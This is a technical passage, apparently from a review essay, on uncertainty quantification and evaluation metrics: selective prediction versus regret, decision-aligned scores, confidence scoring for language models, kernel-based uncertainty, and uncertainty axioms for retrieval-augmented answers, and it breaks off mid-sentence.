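Paplhám and colleagues prove that true total uncertainty, the best score for selective prediction, and true regret are the two ends of one family of scores. Let A(x) be the expected loss of the best possible prediction at x and E(x) the regret. Suppose a user wants to accept as many inputs as possible while keeping the average loss on accepted inputs below r and the average regret below γ. Provided that the averages are finite and no group of inputs ties exactly at the threshold, the best rule is

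$$\text{accept } x \quad\text{if}\quad (1-\lambda)A(x)+\lambda E(x)\le\tau,\qquad \tfrac12\le\lambda\le 1 .$$

To see why, give each limit a price, ν_r for loss and ν_γ for regret. Accepting x gains one unit of coverage and costs

$$\nu_r\,[A(x)+E(x)-r]+\nu_\gamma\,[E(x)-\gamma].$$

The user should accept x when this cost is at most 1. Collecting terms gives A(x) the weight ν_r and E(x) the weight ν_r + ν_γ. Rescaling these weights to add up to 1 gives the rule. The weight on regret is always at least as large as the other weight because regret counts towards both limits. If only the loss matters, λ is ½ and the rule uses total uncertainty. If only regret matters, λ is 1.

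An example adapted from the paper compares two photographs. The first is truly ambiguous between cat and dog, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, so A is 1 bit and E is 0. The second is certainly a cat, but the model gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so A is 0 and E is 0.86 bits. Selective prediction rejects the first photograph before the second, and the regret task does the opposite. The order changes at λ = 0.54.

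Expected loss and regret rarely rank the CIFAR-10 images very differently. People agree about most of the images, so the best possible loss is low and regret makes up 69 per cent of the networks' expected log loss. The rank correlation between expected loss and regret across images is 0.99, so an estimator that ranks images well by one will almost inevitably rank them well by the other. This explains the agreement of 0.96 between the two tasks.

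The agreement can disappear when the model gets closer to the true distribution. On Treeversity#6, a dataset of tree photographs, training on the full annotator distributions instead of one label per image reduced the regret's share of the loss from 59 to 23 per cent and the correlation between loss and regret from 0.95 to 0.52. The two tasks' rankings of the methods went from nearly identical (0.98) to almost unrelated (0.25), while the regret rankings from different training runs still agreed at 0.82. This is good evidence for the explanation, but it comes from one dataset. On another dataset, Pig, the correlation between loss and regret was also low (0.50), but the two tasks' rankings still agreed at 0.81.

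The theorem also suggests a test of whether separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates are useful. If they are, some weighted sum of them should come closer to the best possible trade-offs than either estimate alone or their unweighted sum. For the median method, the best weighted sum reduced the distance from the optimum by only 4 per cent on Pig and 9 per cent on Treeversity#6, even though the experimenters chose the weights on the test data.

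Mucsányi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in a different way. For each of the twelve methods they examined on ImageNet, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78, which they took as a failure to separate the two. Paplhám and colleagues object that the true quantities can also be correlated, and on CIFAR-10H their correlation is 0.87. The objection is right in principle, but it may not explain the high correlations on ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that the unavoidable correlation due to the data there was at most 0.45, and they found two scores from different methods with a correlation of only 0.15.

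### Weaknesses of the regret evidence

The proportions of human labels only approximate the true distribution, so sampling error can be mistaken for regret. Suppose two classes are equally likely and the model correctly gives each a probability of 0.5. The proportions among fifty annotators will rarely be exactly equal, so the measured log-loss regret averages about 0.015 bits instead of zero. With ten annotators, it averages about 0.08 bits. The error is largest for ambiguous images, so measured regret resembles aleatoric uncertainty more than true regret does.

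The CIFAR-10 networks also learned from the dataset's original labels, while the evaluation used votes collected later from other people. If the two groups labelled blurry images differently, a network that had learned the original labelling perfectly would still have nonzero regret. Paplhám and colleagues avoided this mismatch on DCIC and APPA-REAL by training on the annotators' own distributions.

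Their regret measures how far a prediction falls short of the best one for any reason, including too little data, too small a network or failed optimisation. Someone who reserves "epistemic" for what more data would fix will find this too broad. The experiments used only one network architecture per dataset, with three training runs (five on APPA-REAL). Rankings in other benchmarks have changed between datasets, so the exact correlations may not hold for larger models.

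The theoretical disagreement does not depend on these approximations. Paplhám and colleagues also constructed a regression problem with one input variable in which they knew every relevant quantity, and used each task's best score to select 20 per cent of the inputs. The inputs selected for both selective prediction and the regret task made up 26 per cent of those selected for either. The same overlap between selective prediction and any of the remaining tasks was at most 1 per cent.

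### Several quantities or invalid tests

Paplhám and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty means something different in each task, and that researchers should say which decision an estimate is meant to support. Mucsányi and colleagues similarly say that there is no general uncertainty, only a spectrum of tasks. This view fits the differences between losses well, since the same prediction can have regret under log loss and none under zero-one loss, and neither value is the more correct measure of the model's ignorance.

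The reading is less convincing for outlier detection. The best outlier score is the same for every model, however much the model has learned, so it is odd to call that score a kind of uncertainty the model has. Expected error reduction does depend on what the model has learned, but also on how common similar inputs will be, so it is more natural to call it the value of a label than the uncertainty of a prediction.

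One could instead argue that these tasks are invalid tests of epistemic uncertainty. A valid test of a quantity should at least give a top score to an estimator that reports the quantity's true value. If the quantity is regret, outlier detection fails this condition in theory, and active learning failed it in the DCIC experiments. Selective prediction fails it whenever loss and regret order the inputs differently, although its rankings are usually correct.

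This argument works only for readers who agree that regret is the right quantity. Wizgall and colleagues, who want epistemic uncertainty to be high where a model is right only by luck, would also reject the regret task. True regret's poor performance in active learning would not count against their definition. To test it that way, they would have to repeat the experiment with the true values under their own definition, and they can compute those only for artificial outcomes.

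The two readings are therefore compatible. Which tasks are valid tests depends on the quantity a researcher has chosen to estimate, and the evidence does not favour one quantity for every use. Each task is still a good test of how well an estimator performs that task. For example, a laboratory that wants to reduce labelling should use the estimator that saves the most labels, whether or not it measures regret.

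Averaging an estimator's ranks over several tasks would not resolve the disagreement, because the average depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. Near and far outlier detection gave almost the same ranking of the methods on CIFAR-10H, so a benchmark with both would in effect count outlier detection twice.

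## Building a domain's costs into the evaluation score

An evaluator who knows which decision a model will support, and what each mistake costs, can use the model's predictions to make that decision on labelled data and add up the costs. The designers of a general benchmark don't know who will use the models or for what, so they usually report log loss, Brier loss, accuracy or calibration error. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), a study of weather-dependent decisions, points out that every proper scoring rule comes from some cost function, so choosing even a standard one that looks neutral, such as log loss, means assuming that its costs suit the task.

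### Decision-alignment

Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, ask which scores rank models by their usefulness when the exact decision is open. They start from a family of decisions that differ in some parameter t, such as the relative cost of two errors. Let L_t(f, y) be the average loss of a user who takes the best action according to the predictions f when the true labels are y. A score M, where lower is better, is decision-aligned with the family if there is a weighting π of the parameter such that, for any labels y, some strictly increasing function h_y satisfies

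$$h_y\big(M(f,y)\big)=\int L_t(f,y)\,\pi(t)\,dt \quad\text{for all } f .$$

They call π a prior, although its weights need not add up to 1. Since h_y changes only the scale of the score, the definition depends only on rankings. Schneider and colleagues prove that the definition holds exactly when a lower score always means a lower expected loss and equal scores mean equal expected losses.

The definition excludes calibration error for any decision that users make one case at a time. Expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin. Suppose four patients, one of them sick, all have predictions between 0.2 and 0.3, so the observed frequency is 0.25. The model now raises its prediction for one healthy patient from 0.22 to 0.28:

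| Prediction for each of the other three | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 0.24 | 0.015 | 0 |

The same change makes the calibration error worse in the first row and better in the second. But the decision to treat this patient depends only on the patient's own prediction, so the change must affect the expected loss the same way in both rows. Therefore, no weighting of costs can reproduce the calibration error's ranking. For the same reason, none can reproduce the rankings given by the area under the risk–coverage curve or the share of correctly ordered pairs of right and wrong predictions.

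Calibration still matters. A doctor who treats every patient with a predicted risk above 0.1 relies on a prediction of 0.1 meaning about 10 per cent. But the result means that the size of the calibration error doesn't reliably show how much worse miscalibration makes the doctor's decisions. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), which proposes another cost-sensitive score, acknowledges that the result also affects how to interpret the calibration checks in its own experiments.

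Other decisions do involve the whole dataset. If a clinic can scan only 20 of 1,000 patients, it matters only which 20 have the highest predictions. Lowering the prediction for the patient ranked 500th from 0.2 to 0.1 changes the log loss but not who gets scanned. Schneider and colleagues prove that none of the seven common classification scores they examined is decision-aligned with this kind of selection.

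### The costs hidden in common scores

For decisions between two actions, log loss, Brier loss and accuracy are all decision-aligned, but each with its own prior. Scale the costs so that an unnecessary treatment costs c and a missed disease costs 1 − c. The best policy is then to treat when the probability of disease is above c. As *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) recounts, Schervish showed that every proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of such costs, assuming that users set their thresholds optimally. The weights for three common scores are:

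| Score | Weight on cost c | Implied belief about costs |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1/(c(1 − c)) | extreme values of c matter most |
| Brier loss | 2 | every value of c matters equally |
| Accuracy | all the weight at c = 0.5 | the two errors cost the same |

Brier loss here is (f − y)², half the two-class sum used earlier. To see where the first weight comes from, take a sick patient with a predicted probability f. Every doctor whose c is at least f leaves the patient untreated and loses 1 − c. Adding up these losses with the weight for log loss gives

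$$\int_f^1 (1-c)\,\frac{1}{c(1-c)}\,dc=-\ln f ,$$

which is the log loss. A constant weight of 2 gives (1 − f)², the Brier loss.

Schneider and colleagues call all three priors "pathological". The case for calling log loss's prior that is strong. Raising a sick patient's prediction from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the log loss by 2.3 nats, as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1. Yet the first improvement matters only to doctors for whom a missed disease is between 99 and 999 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Accuracy suits users for whom the two errors are equally bad, which is true of few medical decisions.

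The label seems too harsh for Brier loss, because weighting all values of c equally is defensible when nothing is known about the costs. But a medical benchmark's designers know something about the costs, and Brier loss puts half its weight on values of c above 0.5, where treating a healthy patient is worse than missing a disease.

### An example with two models

Return to the doctor for whom a missed disease costs nine times as much as an unnecessary treatment, so that c, her threshold for treatment, is 0.1. Two models each assess one sick patient and one healthy one:

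| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the sick patient | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Probability for the healthy patient | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Log loss (nats) | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Brier loss | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| Missed diseases at a threshold of 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unnecessary treatments at a threshold of 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Model B is better on all three standard scores, but this doctor makes a serious error only when she uses B. With A, she treats the sick patient and does not treat the healthy one.

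When c is between 0.05 and 0.15, A leads to a lower cost because only B's prediction for the healthy patient is above the threshold. When c is between 0.30 and 0.70, B leads to a lower cost because only A's prediction for the sick patient is below it. For all other values, the two models lead to the same decisions. The standard scores favour B because they put a lot of weight on the second range, which is irrelevant to this doctor.

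### Prior-weighted utility metrics

Schneider and colleagues propose choosing the prior openly. Their prior-weighted utility metrics average the loss over a family of decisions, with weights based on what is known about the domain. The evaluator picks the family, finds a typical value of its parameter, and decides how widely to spread the weight around that value.

For decisions between two actions, their default prior is Beta(2, 10), whose density is proportional to c(1 − c)⁹ and peaks at c = 0.1. Its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles correspond to a missed disease being about 29, 5.8 and 1.7 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. They advise evaluators to check that each ratio is plausible for the intended use and to repeat the evaluation with at least one other prior. They also advise against tuning the prior on data, because it describes the users' circumstances and not the models.

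In the treatment example, B still has the lower expected loss under this default, at 0.022 compared with 0.037 for A. About 41 per cent of the prior's weight is on the range where A is better, and only 11 per cent is on the range where B is better. But in the range where B is better, A's error is a missed disease, which is several times as harmful as B's unnecessary treatment. A Beta(3, 19) prior also peaks at 0.1 but is more concentrated, and it reverses the result, with expected losses of 0.010 for A and 0.029 for B. The prior's spread therefore needs to be chosen as well as its most likely cost, because the spread can change which model has the lower expected loss.

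To test the metrics, Schneider and colleagues trained ten classifiers on each of five small public datasets and ranked them by each score. They then ranked the same classifiers by the losses they caused at costs drawn from the default prior. The agreement between two rankings is measured by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The medians over 100 repetitions were:

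| Dataset | Log loss | Brier loss | Accuracy | Calibration error | Prior-weighted metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Ionosphere | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Mushroom | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Sonar | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The prior-weighted metric did best on every dataset, but its lead over log loss was modest. Ten models form 45 pairs, so a difference of 0.1 in τ corresponds to only about two pairs. The test also gave the metric an advantage by drawing the costs from the metric's own prior. Schneider and colleagues also moved the peak of the test costs from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 while leaving the metric unchanged. Its agreement fell only slightly, and it remained among the best scores even at 0.9. This suggests that moderate errors in the prior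 do little harm, at least when the models differ in overall quality.

The gains were larger in regression, where a user could accept a numerical prediction and incur its squared error, or abstain and incur a fixed penalty. The matching metric had a τ between 0.33 and 0.92 on five datasets, while τ for log loss ranged from −0.48 to 0.81. For Gaussian forecasts, log loss weights an abstention penalty λ by 1/λ², so it mostly reflects users whose penalty is close to zero. This weighting holds only if one excludes variances and penalties below some minimum.

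Other results were weaker. When the task was to select the few cases most likely to be positive, the matching metric came first on only three of five datasets, and on one dataset its τ was −0.11. With more than two classes, Brier loss did about as well as the prior-weighted metric.

Three case studies used payoffs that differed from the metrics' assumptions. In the first, a Belgian wind farm had to sell electricity a day ahead and risked a penalty if its production differed from its bid. Schneider and colleagues trained ten forecasting models on data from June to November 2024 and simulated the bids for December. The two prior-weighted metrics had the highest median τ, 0.16, compared with 0.09 for squared error, −0.16 for log loss and −0.24 for calibration error. Schneider and colleagues describe their metrics' agreement as stable and positive, but the 5th percentiles of τ for the two metrics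 were −0.16 and −0.11. A τ of 0.16 means that a metric ordered only 58 per cent of pairs of models correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is weak evidence that the metrics would have helped the wind farm choose a model.

In the second case study, a lender decided which customers to approve for credit. A default cost 75 per cent of the credit line, and wrongly refusing a customer cost the profit the lender would have made. The metric for two-way decisions agreed best with the lender's payoff, although on one of the two datasets the customers' actual thresholds were far from the metric's prior. In the third case study, an investor with a fixed budget chose which personal loans to fund, and the metric for selecting top cases came second.

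### Scoring answers and uncertainty together

Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, apply a similar idea to systems that give an answer with an uncertainty value, including language models. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs 1 and rejecting any answer costs γ. By Chow's rule, the user should accept an answer when its stated probability of error, u, is at most γ. ECUAS, short for expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems, averages the resulting cost over all values of γ, with weights proportional to γⁿ⁻¹. When there are many possible answers, the score for one question is

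$$u^{\,n+1}+\frac{n+1}{n}\,(1-u^{n})\,\mathbb 1[\text{wrong}]\quad (n>0),\qquad u-\ln(u)\,\mathbb 1[\text{wrong}]\quad (n=0),$$

where 𝟙[wrong] is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The parameter n determines which users count most:

| Answer | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, stated with 95% confidence | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.00 |
| Right, 50% confidence | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
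| Wrong, 50% confidence | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.01 |
| Wrong, 95% confidence | 3.05 | 1.90 | 1.01 |

With n = 0, most of the weight is on users who lose little by rejecting an answer, so the score penalizes confident errors very heavily. With n = 1, all rejection costs count equally, and the formula simplifies to the error rate plus the Brier loss of the stated confidence. With n = 128, nearly all the weight is on users for whom rejecting an answer is almost as bad as accepting a wrong one. They accept nearly everything, so the score is close to the error rate.

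Unlike the area under the risk–coverage curve, ECUAS depends on the uncertainty values themselves as well as their order. When Estienne and colleagues recalibrated VGG19, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-100 photographs, its error rate stayed about the same and the area rose slightly, from 0.082 to 0.092. But ECUAS with n = 0 fell from 0.97 to 0.50. A system that always reports the overall class frequencies would score 1. Before recalibration, then, a user who compared the confidence values with a rejection cost would have gained almost nothing from the classifier, and the area could not have shown this.

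They also compared three ways of getting a confidence value from language models on 455 trivia questions, for which people had checked the answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, an older Google model, the results were:

| Source of the confidence value | Error rate | Risk–coverage area | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the generated text | 0.119 | 0.025 | 0.272 | 0.182 | 0.120 |
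| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.119 | 0.026 | 0.573 | 0.205 | 0.132 |
| Asking the model to state a probability | 0.108 | 0.024 | 0.462 | 0.188 | 0.109 |

The three areas are almost equal. Asking for a stated probability gave the fewest errors and the best score at n = 128, while the probability of the generated text was clearly best at n = 0. The best method is therefore different for a user who accepts nearly every answer than for one who wants to avoid confident errors.

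The scores also depend on correct labels. When another language model judged the answers that did not exactly match the reference, the ranking sometimes changed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro at n = 0, the stated probability scored 0.465 with the automatic labels, worse than the text probability's 0.329. With human labels, it scored 0.185, better than the text probability's 0.278.

The derivation also shows which probability a language model should report. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4 and "the city of Paris" 0.3, the probability that its answer is right is at least 0.7, because both wordings mean the same thing. A user with a rejection cost of 0.5 should accept the answer, but would reject it if the model reported only the first wording's probability.

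### Choosing the costs

Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 for high-stakes uses. But its weight, 1/γ, grows without limit as the cost of rejection falls, which is the feature that Schneider and colleagues criticise in log loss. The disagreement is about how extreme the users' costs are. If a wrong answer can have a thousand times the cost of a rejection, the severe penalty for errors made with near certainty is appropriate. If the ratio never exceeds 50, the evaluator can set the weight to zero for values of γ below 0.02, because any non-negative weighting with a finite result gives a proper score.

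The most obvious objection to both methods is that the evaluator must choose a prior. A company could look for one that favours its own model, a risk Schneider and colleagues acknowledge. Standard scores limit that freedom by fixing the weights in advance, but those weights may suit nobody. I think an explicit prior is better when the evaluator publishes it before seeing the results, because others can then dispute it and recalculate the scores.

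An average over users may favour the wrong model for a particular user. The default prior favours model B, although the doctor with c = 0.1 would do better with A. One remedy is a Murphy diagram, which plots each model's loss at each value of the cost. If one model has the lower loss everywhere, no prior is needed to choose between them. If the curves cross, as they do for A and B, users can compare the models at their own cost.

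Users can also differ in ways that a prior over costs does not cover. Two hospitals may agree about costs but have different shares of sick patients, so *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* fixes the cost ratio and averages over different patient populations. *Pandora's Regret* (2026) considers a different kind of decision, in which someone checks possible causes one by one until finding the right one. It accounts for known differences in cost by dividing each cause's probability by the cost of checking it, so a cause with probability 0.3 and cost 1 comes before one with probability 0.6 and cost 10. When the task is known and has a measurable payoff, *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (2025) uses scoring rules that give more weight to the outcomes that matter most to the user.

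All these scores evaluate a single predictive distribution, so, like calibration, they cannot test how well an estimator separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Schneider and colleagues leave extending the scores to second-order distributions for future work.

### What properness still contributes

Properness resembles an axiom in that it is a formal requirement that applies whatever the costs are. It rules out scores that reward misreporting. A score built from a decision problem can still reward misreporting if its loss depends directly on the model's report, as well as on the user's action and the outcome. Properness does not determine which score to use, since log loss and Brier loss are both proper and both rank the doctor's models in the wrong order.

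One of Schneider and colleagues' metrics is not proper, although they state that all of them are. In this metric, an investor picks the assets with the highest expected return minus a penalty for variance, and the penalty is computed from the model's own predicted variance. Suppose the true expected returns are 10 and 8, the variances are 4 and 1, and the penalty equals the variance. If the model predicts these values correctly, the investor picks the second asset, for an expected utility of 8 − 1 = 7. If it instead predicts variances close to zero, the investor picks the first, riskier asset, yet the metric gives an expected utility of almost 10.

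This metric had some of the highest agreement in the experiments, with a τ between 0.81 and 0.96, but the utility it was compared with also subtracts the reported variance. Because both reward understating risk, the experiment could not expose this fault, but checking whether the metric is proper does. Calculating the investor's utility from the actual returns, with large losses counting more than equally large gains, would remove the reward for understating risk.

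## Building a domain's requirements into the uncertainty measure

Someone who knows the loss from each mistake can derive an uncertainty measure from it, as Hofman and colleagues do for classification. People often don't know all these losses but do know how the measure should respond. An insurer may want uncertainty to grow with the size of a rare claim, and the developers of a question-answering system may want it to rise when a source contradicts the answer. They can choose a measure that responds this way or state the requirement as an axiom for their application.

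### Choosing how different two outcomes are

In regression, a user can start from a function κ(v, w) that says how different two outcomes are and equals zero when they are the same. It is the reverse of a kernel, which measures similarity. The kernel score of a forecast P when the outcome is y is

$$S(P,y)=\mathbb E[\kappa(X,y)]-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E[\kappa(X,X')],$$

where X and X′ are independent draws from P. If P is right, the expected score is half the average difference between two draws. This is the measure of total uncertainty, and it splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts in the same way as the earlier loss-based measures.

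*Generalized Engression Models* (2026) lists several choices of κ. One is a power of the distance d between the outcomes. The squared distance gives the variance, and the plain distance gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is common in weather forecasting. Another choice is 1 − exp(−d²/2γ²), which comes from the Gaussian kernel and never exceeds 1. The bandwidth γ determines how soon it levels off.

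Suppose an insurer's forecast gives a 99 per cent chance of no claim and a 1 per cent chance of a £10,000 claim. With amounts in thousands of pounds, total uncertainty is 0.99 under squared distance, 0.099 under plain distance, and 0.0099 under the Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 1. Increasing the possible claim to £100,000 raises the first two values to 99 and 0.99 but leaves the third at 0.0099. The Gaussian kernel does not suit this insurer, because the size of a claim makes no difference once it is well above the bandwidth.

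The choice also affects epistemic uncertainty. Suppose each of ten ensemble members predicts a single number. For one input, nine members predict 0 and one predicts 10. For another, five predict 0 and five predict 3.

| κ | One member at 10 | Even split, 3 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 9.0 | 2.25 |
| Plain distance | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 1 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The Gaussian kernel is better if the stray prediction comes from a failed training run, because it limits the influence of any one member, but squared distance is better if the prediction is a real warning. The kernel's bandwidth also matters, because at 0.01, members that disagree by 0.1 about a normal input give almost the same uncertainty as members that disagree by 10 about an outlier.

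In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression*, Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026) develop a family of uncertainty measures from strictly proper kernel scores. They prove correspondences between properties of the kernel and the behaviour of the measure, and say that the kernel governs the measure's sensitivity to tails and response to outliers. Their experiments include spatial and functional data, where the outcome is a map or a curve. Different kernels led to different trade-offs, so they recommend choosing the kernel to suit the task.

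The variance-based measure gives zero epistemic uncertainty for the earlier pair of members, which have equal means but variances of 1 and 9. A strictly proper kernel score also avoids this fault, because its excess loss is zero only when two forecasts are identical. The score based on plain distance gives 0.07.

Non-negativity, which the entropy-based measure violates, is also easy to satisfy. The thesis *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) defines a forecast's uncertainty as minus the average similarity of two draws from it. With the Gaussian kernel, this measure is −1 when the forecast is certain. The formula above gives 0 for the same forecast and ranks all forecasts in the same order.

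The outcomes can also be classes instead of numbers. If κ is 1 whenever two classes differ, the kernel score is half the Brier score. A pathologist could instead set κ to 1 for adjacent tumour grades and 2 for grades 1 and 3. A forecast split evenly between grades 1 and 2 would then have an uncertainty of 0.25, and one split evenly between grades 1 and 3 would have 0.50. The Brier score would assign both forecasts the same uncertainty. Distances along a line, like these, give a proper score, but not every κ does.

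### How much the choice of score matters

*Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules*, by Fishkov and colleagues, compares measures based on the CRPS, log loss, squared error and the quadratic score. The quadratic score is −2p(y) + ∫p(t)²dt for a forecast with density p. The experimenters used deep ensembles whose members each predict a normal distribution, and tried several ways of approximating each measure. The results for the approximation that averages over the members were:

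| Score | Selective prediction, total | Selective prediction, epistemic | Outlier detection, epistemic | Active learning, total | Active learning, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.318 | 0.339 | 0.825 | 16.6 | 17.2 |
| Log | 0.323 | 0.397 | 0.827 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Squared error | 0.320 | 0.325 | 0.820 | 16.9 | 17.5 |
| Quadratic | 0.319 | 0.514 | 0.816 | 29.2 | 16.1 |

The outlier detection figures are AUROCs, so higher is better. In the other columns, lower is better. The active learning figures are average ranks among all the measures tested, and random selection had an average rank of 20.5.

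For total uncertainty in selective prediction, the choice of score made almost no difference. One reason is that for a single normal distribution, all four measures increase with the standard deviation, so they rank inputs identically. An ensemble whose members roughly agree is close to this case. Fishkov and colleagues found that different scores gave very similar rankings for total and aleatoric uncertainty and substantially different ones only for epistemic uncertainty.

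The differences in the second column follow how each measure changes with the scale of the predictions. If all the members' means and standard deviations become ten times larger, epistemic uncertainty grows a hundredfold under squared error and tenfold under the CRPS, stays the same under log loss, and falls to a tenth under the quadratic score. The four scores come in the same order in the selective prediction results. A likely explanation is that errors are bigger where the predictions are on a larger scale, so selecting inputs with a measure that shrinks with scale keeps those with bigger errors. This would not explain why total uncertainty under the quadratic score did worse than random selection in active learning.

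Fishkov and colleagues also raised the members' predicted variances while leaving their disagreement unchanged. They expected every measure to increase, but the epistemic ones fell or stayed the same. A fall is reasonable when the task is to forecast a whole density, because a given gap between the means matters less when the outcome is noisier. For small gaps, doubling the standard deviation cuts epistemic uncertainty under log loss to about a quarter. When the task is to report only the mean, the gap causes as much loss as before, so the squared-error measure did not change.

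### The size of the most probable region

Some users need the most likely value, the mode, rather than the average. For example, a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the average of the two routes hits it. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* argues that loss-based measures do not suit such users, citing a 2014 proof that no loss function makes the mode the best prediction in general. It proposes the α-volume, the size of the smallest region that contains probability 1 − α.

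Goring and colleagues describe α as a robustness parameter because it determines how much of the tail the measure leaves out. If 1 per cent of the probability in a standard normal forecast is moved to a second normal distribution centred at 100, the variance rises from 1 to 100, but the length of the 95 per cent region (α = 0.05) rises only from 3.92 to 4.10. This small response is useful if the distant values are errors in the data, but dangerous if they are real events such as floods. A planner who worries about an event with a 1 per cent probability needs an α below 0.01, so that the region has to include some of the second peak. For users who are unsure which α to choose, Goring and colleagues suggest plotting the region's size against α, or averaging it over all values of α, which gives a measure called the integrated volume.

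The next table compares two forecasts. One is an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other is a standard normal.

| Measure | Two peaks | Standard normal | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 25 | 1 | two peaks |
| Kernel measure, plain distance | 2.53 | 0.56 | two peaks |
| Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | two peaks |
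| Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.46 | standard normal |
| Entropy (nats) | −0.19 | 1.42 | standard normal |
| Length of the 68% region | 0.4 | 2.0 | standard normal |

As with the two intervals earlier, the variance ranks the forecasts correctly for someone who reports one number and is scored by squared error, while the region's length ranks them correctly for someone who has to search. If the forecasts are for a missing walker's position on a path, in kilometres, a rescue team that wants a 68 per cent chance of finding the walker needs to search 400 metres under the first forecast and 2 kilometres under the second. The length is also the right measure for the robot if either route will do.

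Someone who has to bet on a single value may agree with either measure, depending on how close the guess must be to win. If the bet pays when the outcome is within 0.2 of the guess, the best guess wins 48 per cent of the time with the two peaks and 16 per cent of the time with the standard normal. If the tolerance is 1, it wins 50 and 68 per cent of the time respectively, so the order reverses, much as it does when the Gaussian kernel's bandwidth changes. Such a bet also weakens the argument from the 2014 proof. The best guess usually approaches the mode as the tolerance shrinks, so users who can say how close a guess must be can still derive their measure from a loss.

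In the selective prediction tests described earlier, the integrated volume lost most of its advantage when the true density was unavailable. The tests used three artificial datasets, one each with normal, skewed and two-peaked outcomes. An ensemble of ten networks predicted the mode for each of 500 test inputs, and the experimenters repeated each test 20 times. With the true density, the α-volume did no worse than variance and entropy, and did better than variance on the two-peaked data.

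The loss in these tests was the log of the true density at the true mode minus its log at the predicted mode. This is a form of regret, because it is zero when the predicted mode is correct, however spread out the outcomes are. For normal outcomes, it equals the squared error of the predicted mode divided by 2σ². Doubling σ while leaving the error unchanged cuts the loss to a quarter but doubles the α-volume, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether a large region is a good reason to abstain.

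In active learning, the volume-based measures did about as well as variance and entropy on the same three datasets and on a simulation of an agent avoiding obstacles. The volume-based measures were at a disadvantage in this comparison because they used only the model's second-order distribution Q, while the epistemic versions of variance and entropy used the true density.

### Axioms for answers based on documents

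Language models often answer questions with the help of documents that a search system has retrieved, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, propose five axioms for how the uncertainty of an answer should change when the model receives a document:

1. If the answer stays the same and the document supports it, uncertainty should fall.
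2. If the answer stays the same and the document contradicts it, uncertainty should rise.
3. If the model switches from an answer that the document contradicts to one that it supports, uncertainty should fall.
4. If the model switches from a supported answer to a contradicted one, uncertainty should rise.
5. If the answer stays the same and the document is irrelevant, uncertainty should stay about the same.

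The task justifies Axioms 3 and 4. Users want uncertainty to indicate whether an answer is wrong, and the axioms assume that the documents are factually correct and do not contradict themselves. Under these assumptions, an answer that the documents contradict is wrong, so the two axioms require wrong answers to have higher uncertainty than right ones.

Soudani and colleagues tested seven existing methods on three sets of factual questions, using two older models, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Almost any document lowered average uncertainty. One method estimates roughly how many different answers appear among ten samples. For Mistral on the PopQA questions, its average fell from 4.18 to 1.08 with a relevant document, and to the same 1.08 with an irrelevant one. The same method gave these averages for Llama 2 on PopQA with one of the search systems:

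| Answer | Required change | Without document | With document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays correct | fall | 2.03 | 1.14 |
| Stays wrong | rise | 2.09 | 1.27 |
| Wrong, then correct | fall | 4.73 | 1.11 |
| Correct, then wrong | rise | 2.56 | 1.41 |

Uncertainty fell in all four cases, so the method satisfied Axioms 1 and 3 but violated 2 and 4. The other methods mostly did the same, and none fully satisfied Axiom 5. However, the test sorted answers by whether they matched the reference answer, without checking what the document said. When a wrong answer stays wrong, the document may support it or be irrelevant. In a second version of the test, a classifier judged whether the document contradicted the answer, and the methods still violated Axioms 2 and 4.

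The proposed correction multiplies the uncertainty by a factor that depends on whether the answer changed and how well the document supports the old and new answers. In the most successful version, the factor is

$$1.20-0.05\,e-0.05\,s_{\text{old}}-0.90\,s_{\text{new}},$$

where e measures the agreement between the two answers, and s_old and s_new are scores between 0 and 1 from MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against documents. An unchanged answer with full support gets a factor of 0.20, and an unchanged answer with no support gets 1.15.

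Some of the results for Llama 2 were as follows, with the AUROC here being the share of correctly ordered pairs of right and wrong answers:
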